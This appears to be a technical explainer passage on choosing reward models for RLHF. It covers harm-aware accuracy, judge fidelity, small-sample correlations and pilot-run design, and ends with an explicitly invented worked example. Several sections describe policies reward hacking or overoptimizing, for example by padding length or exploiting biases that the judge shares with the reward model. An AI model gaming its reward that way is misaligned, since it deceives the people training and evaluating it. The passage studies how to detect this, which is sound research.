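It isn't clear why the starting model matters so much. Reward models slightly favour text from their own model family, which may contribute. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. This matters for a team whose margins changed after it switched to a new base model, because accuracy could stay the same or even rise while the policy gets worse.

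The PPO column shows the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so it doesn't show any later decline. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

Accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows why this is wrong by working out which responses gain probability during policy-gradient training. In its simplest setting, every response has its own adjustable score inside the policy, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. The logit changes at the rate

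probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare response with an excellent one. In one of the paper's experiments, the policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the best response and a 50% chance of writing a mediocre one, and the remaining 45% is split among three bad responses. The table shows the initial rates of change, first with the gold rewards and then with a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest reward.

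| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Rate with gold rewards | Rate with the wrong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the gold rewards, the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the best response becomes less likely at first. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and then learns very slowly because its responses hardly vary. With the wrong proxy, the policy moves directly towards the best response.

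The paper proves that the delay caused by the mediocre response grows without limit as the initial probability of the best response approaches zero. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. If the best and mediocre responses share features, learning one can help with learning the other, and the delay may disappear. If their features conflict, the policy may never reach the best response.

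Reward model errors can therefore be beneficial, benign or harmful. Underrating a mediocre response can be beneficial if the policy produces it more often than the best one. Unless the response is the best one available, an error is usually benign if the response's proxy reward is below the policy's average, because the response then tends to lose probability. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces are also benign, at least for a while. The familiar harmful error is scoring a poor response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A subtler harmful error is giving a common but poor response a middling reward, because the policy can stall on that response even though the best one still has the highest reward.

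These cases can't be distinguished by the average margin. In the example, the wrong proxy reduces the gap between the mediocre and bad responses from 1.8 to 0 but increases the gap between the best and mediocre responses from 0.2 to 2. A reward model whose margins have shrunk mainly between mediocre and bad responses could be better for training a policy than it was before.

An experiment with partial credit shows the same effect in a real language model. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. In the main setting, rewarding only fully correct responses taught the policy both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the constraints were about equally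 easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work well.

### Harm-aware accuracy

The paper turns this classification into a measure that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. A pair counts as correct if

score of rejected response < the larger of (score of preferred response, policy's average score on that prompt).

Suppose the policy's average score is 1.0. If the preferred response scores 0.4 and the rejected one 0.7, the ranking is wrong, but the pair counts as correct because neither response is likely to gain probability. If the rejected response scores 1.5 instead, the pair counts as an error. The researchers estimated the average from ten of the policy's own responses to each prompt. They also tried giving more weight to pairs of responses the policy was likely to write, but this didn't help consistently.

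Harm-aware accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every score halves, the policy's average halves too, and every comparison comes out the same. Harm-aware accuracy therefore can't replace measuring margins, but it may show whether a change in ranking affects the responses that matter.

To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies on 13 reward models each, with three seeds per combination. They used RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward, recalculated from the published results. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would have lost by choosing the reward model that scored highest on that measure.

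| Starting policy | Correlation: accuracy | Correlation: harm-aware | Gain lost: accuracy | Gain lost: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but every correlation was below 0.4 and one was negative. It selected the best reward model for both Llama policies, but that was the same model both times. For the Qwen policy, it gave the same ranking as ordinary accuracy. That policy had no instruction training, so its average scores were probably too low for the new rule to excuse many errors.

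No single score for the reward model InternLM2-1.8B could have predicted its results with all four policies. Its accuracy on the same pairs was 82.8% throughout. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain in gold reward with the OLMo policy (0.281) and the smallest with the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy (0.220). With the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, gold reward fell by 1.945, although every other reward model raised it. With the Qwen policy, it fell by 0.969, while the other reward models raised it by at least 2.

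The choice of test prompts also mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with these results and predicted them much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training. Benchmark accuracy was a better predictor in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong. The newer experiments normalized the rewards in each batch, so they did not test the effect of a uniform shrink in the scores.

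### Right for the wrong reason

A generative reward model writes an explanation before choosing between two responses, so researchers can check its reasoning as well as its choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with almost equal accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B chose correctly on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. The researchers used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on independent tests while the other kept improving.

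Gemini 3 Pro then compared each explanation with a reference explanation based on the human comments. In one example, someone's presentation went badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. The explanation missed the deciding reason in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The paper's fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both the right choice and the right reason, was 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

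Across the reward models in the study, the policy's average test score had a correlation of 0.366 with label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with the fidelity score. This difference depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, whose exact policy scores are in the published tables, the correlations are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, although it agreed well with people on a check of 53 cases.

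The fidelity score doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model, which outputs a reward without reasons. The nearest equivalent is to change only the deciding fact in a response, or only its formatting, and see which change affects the reward.

### How many reward models support each correlation

In a correlation between a benchmark and policy results, each reward model is one data point, no matter how many response pairs it has scored. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models recognize what individual users want, then compared the benchmark's ranking with the quality of trained policies. They note that each accuracy, measured on about 1,000 pairs per topic, is precise to about 3 percentage points. That precision doesn't make up for having only six reward models in the comparison with policies.

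The intervals below use the standard approximation for a correlation, which assumes the reward models are independent. Many of them share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

| Offline measure | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2 score | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
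| Harm-aware accuracy, best case | RLOO | 13 | 0.39 | −0.20 to 0.77 |
| Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | PPO | about 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | PPO | about 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Personalized RewardBench ranking | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the best-of-n result is precise. The fidelity score may be a better predictor than label accuracy, but their intervals overlap, and seven reward models are too few to show how much better. Choosing between two versions of one reward model is harder, since they will usually differ less than the models in these studies.

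### Setting up a pilot run

A pilot test compares two short policy training runs, one with the old reward model and one with the new. Both runs should start from the checkpoint that the full run will use, because the InternLM2 results show that a reward model can help one small policy and ruin another. The prompts, sampling settings and KL weight should also match.

If the new reward model's scores are smaller, it is worth adding a third run with the scores multiplied back to the old scale, using the ratio of the two fitted temperature multipliers as the factor. If this run matches the one with the old reward model and the unscaled run doesn't, the problem is the scale of the scores, and changing the KL weight or learning rate may be enough to fix it.

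Each version needs at least three seeds. For the larger Llama policy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, gold gains under different reward models ranged from 0.220 to 0.374, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.018. Three seeds are enough for differences of that size, but not when training sometimes fails completely, as in the experiment with two constraints. Results there varied even with the same seed because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable.

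**Choosing the judge.** The judge that scores the policies should have played no part in their training. Preferably, it should also come from a different model family and be trained on different preference data, which makes it less likely to share the reward model's errors. The judge compares the trained policy's response with the starting policy's on each of about 1,000 held-out prompts, with the responses unlabeled and in random order. A win rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. People should also judge a few hundred of the pairs to check that the judge's preferences match theirs on the new responses.

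Before training starts, the team should write down a stopping rule that sets the maximum number of steps, the maximum KL divergence, how often to test the policy, and what counts as a failure, such as a win rate at least 4 points below its earlier peak in two consecutive tests. Without such a rule, the team may be tempted to stop each run when its result looks best. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest of their measured win rates will be about 2.4 points too high on average. The team should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and a separate set to measure the win rate it reports.

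Comparing policies at equal training steps shows which reward model improves the policy faster, while comparing them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy shows which one produces more improvement for the same amount of change. Both comparisons are useful because a reward model that improves the policy slowly can look bad at equal steps but good at equal KL.

Plotting proxy gain on the horizontal axis against win rate on the vertical axis, with one point per checkpoint, can show whether the policy is learning slowly or overoptimizing. Each reward model's gains should be divided by its within-prompt spread on the starting policy's responses. If learning is only slow, the points follow the old reward model's curve but don't get as far along it. If the policy is overoptimizing, proxy gain keeps rising while win rate levels off or falls.

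**Reading the responses with the highest rewards**, about 50 from each run, and those on which the reward model and the judge disagree most can reveal what the policy has learned to exploit. It also helps to track average length and the share of responses with lists. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer outputs, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

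### A worked example

The figures below are invented. A team compares its old reward model with two retrained candidates, A and B. All three have the same pairwise accuracy, but both candidates have smaller margins than the old model. Proxy gains are in the common units described above, and each figure is averaged over three seeds.

| Step | Old: KL | Old: proxy gain | Old: win rate | A: KL | A: proxy gain | A: win rate | B: KL | B: proxy gain | B: win rate |
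|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 56% | 0.9 | 0.25 | 53% | 2 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.9 | 61% | 2 | 0.5 | 56% | 5 | 1.0 | 57% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.2 | 64% | 3.4 | 0.7 | 59% | 9 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 400 | 14 | 1.4 | 65% | 5 | 0.9 | 61% | 14 | 2.0 | 50% |

At step 200, both candidates look worse than the old reward model, with policy win rates of 56% for A and 57% for B, compared with 61%. At equal KL, only B looks worse. The policy trained on A matches the old policy's 61% at a KL of 5, although it takes 400 steps to get there instead of 200. The policy trained on B reaches a KL of 5 at step 200 and wins only 57% of comparisons.

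The policy improves slowly under candidate A. A's points on the plot lie on the old reward model's curve, and its win rate is still rising at the end. The team could train for longer or enlarge the scores, then check whether the policy reaches 65%. If A's KL had levelled off at about 2, the KL penalty would probably have become too strong for the smaller scores, and longer training alone would not help.

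Candidate B leads to overoptimization. Between steps 200 and 400, its proxy gain doubles while the win rate falls from 57% to 50%, so the judge no longer prefers the trained policy to the starting one. Larger scores or more steps would make this worse. Stopping at step 200 would limit the damage, but the policy would still be behind the old one at the same KL. The team should therefore find out what B is rewarding and retrain it.

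### What a short run cannot detect

A pilot may end before the policy starts to get worse. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a trained judge that reasoned before choosing. Their gold model's rating of the policy peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge never got near that peak, but was rated 542 at step 460. Ending a pilot near the peak would have made the trained judge look better, even though its policy was rated lower by step 460.

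Rare errors in the reward model are also easy to miss. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that wrong scores for responses the policy rarely writes have little effect, but the guarantee weakens as training continues, and keeping it for longer requires those responses to be exponentially rarer at the start. A flaw that appears in one response in 10,000 may therefore have no effect in a pilot of a few hundred steps but come to dominate the policy's responses in a much longer run. Sampling many responses from the starting policy and reading those with the highest rewards gives some protection, because best-of-n can find such a flaw without any training.

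Testing only a few training runs can also miss occasional failures. If one run in five collapses, the chance of seeing no collapse is 51% with three seeds and 33% with five. Overall win rates can hide harm to a small group of prompts. If coding questions make up 5% of the test set and the policy's win rate on them falls by 20 points, the overall win rate falls by only one point. Any category in which margins shrank unusually far therefore needs its own test set.

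A pilot also can't reveal a preference that the judge shares with the reward model. If both favor confident answers, the proxy reward and the win rate will rise together while people become less satisfied, and longer training won't expose the problem. Only ratings from people or tests with known correct answers can expose it. These checks need to continue into the full run, when the policy begins to write responses that never appeared in the pilot.
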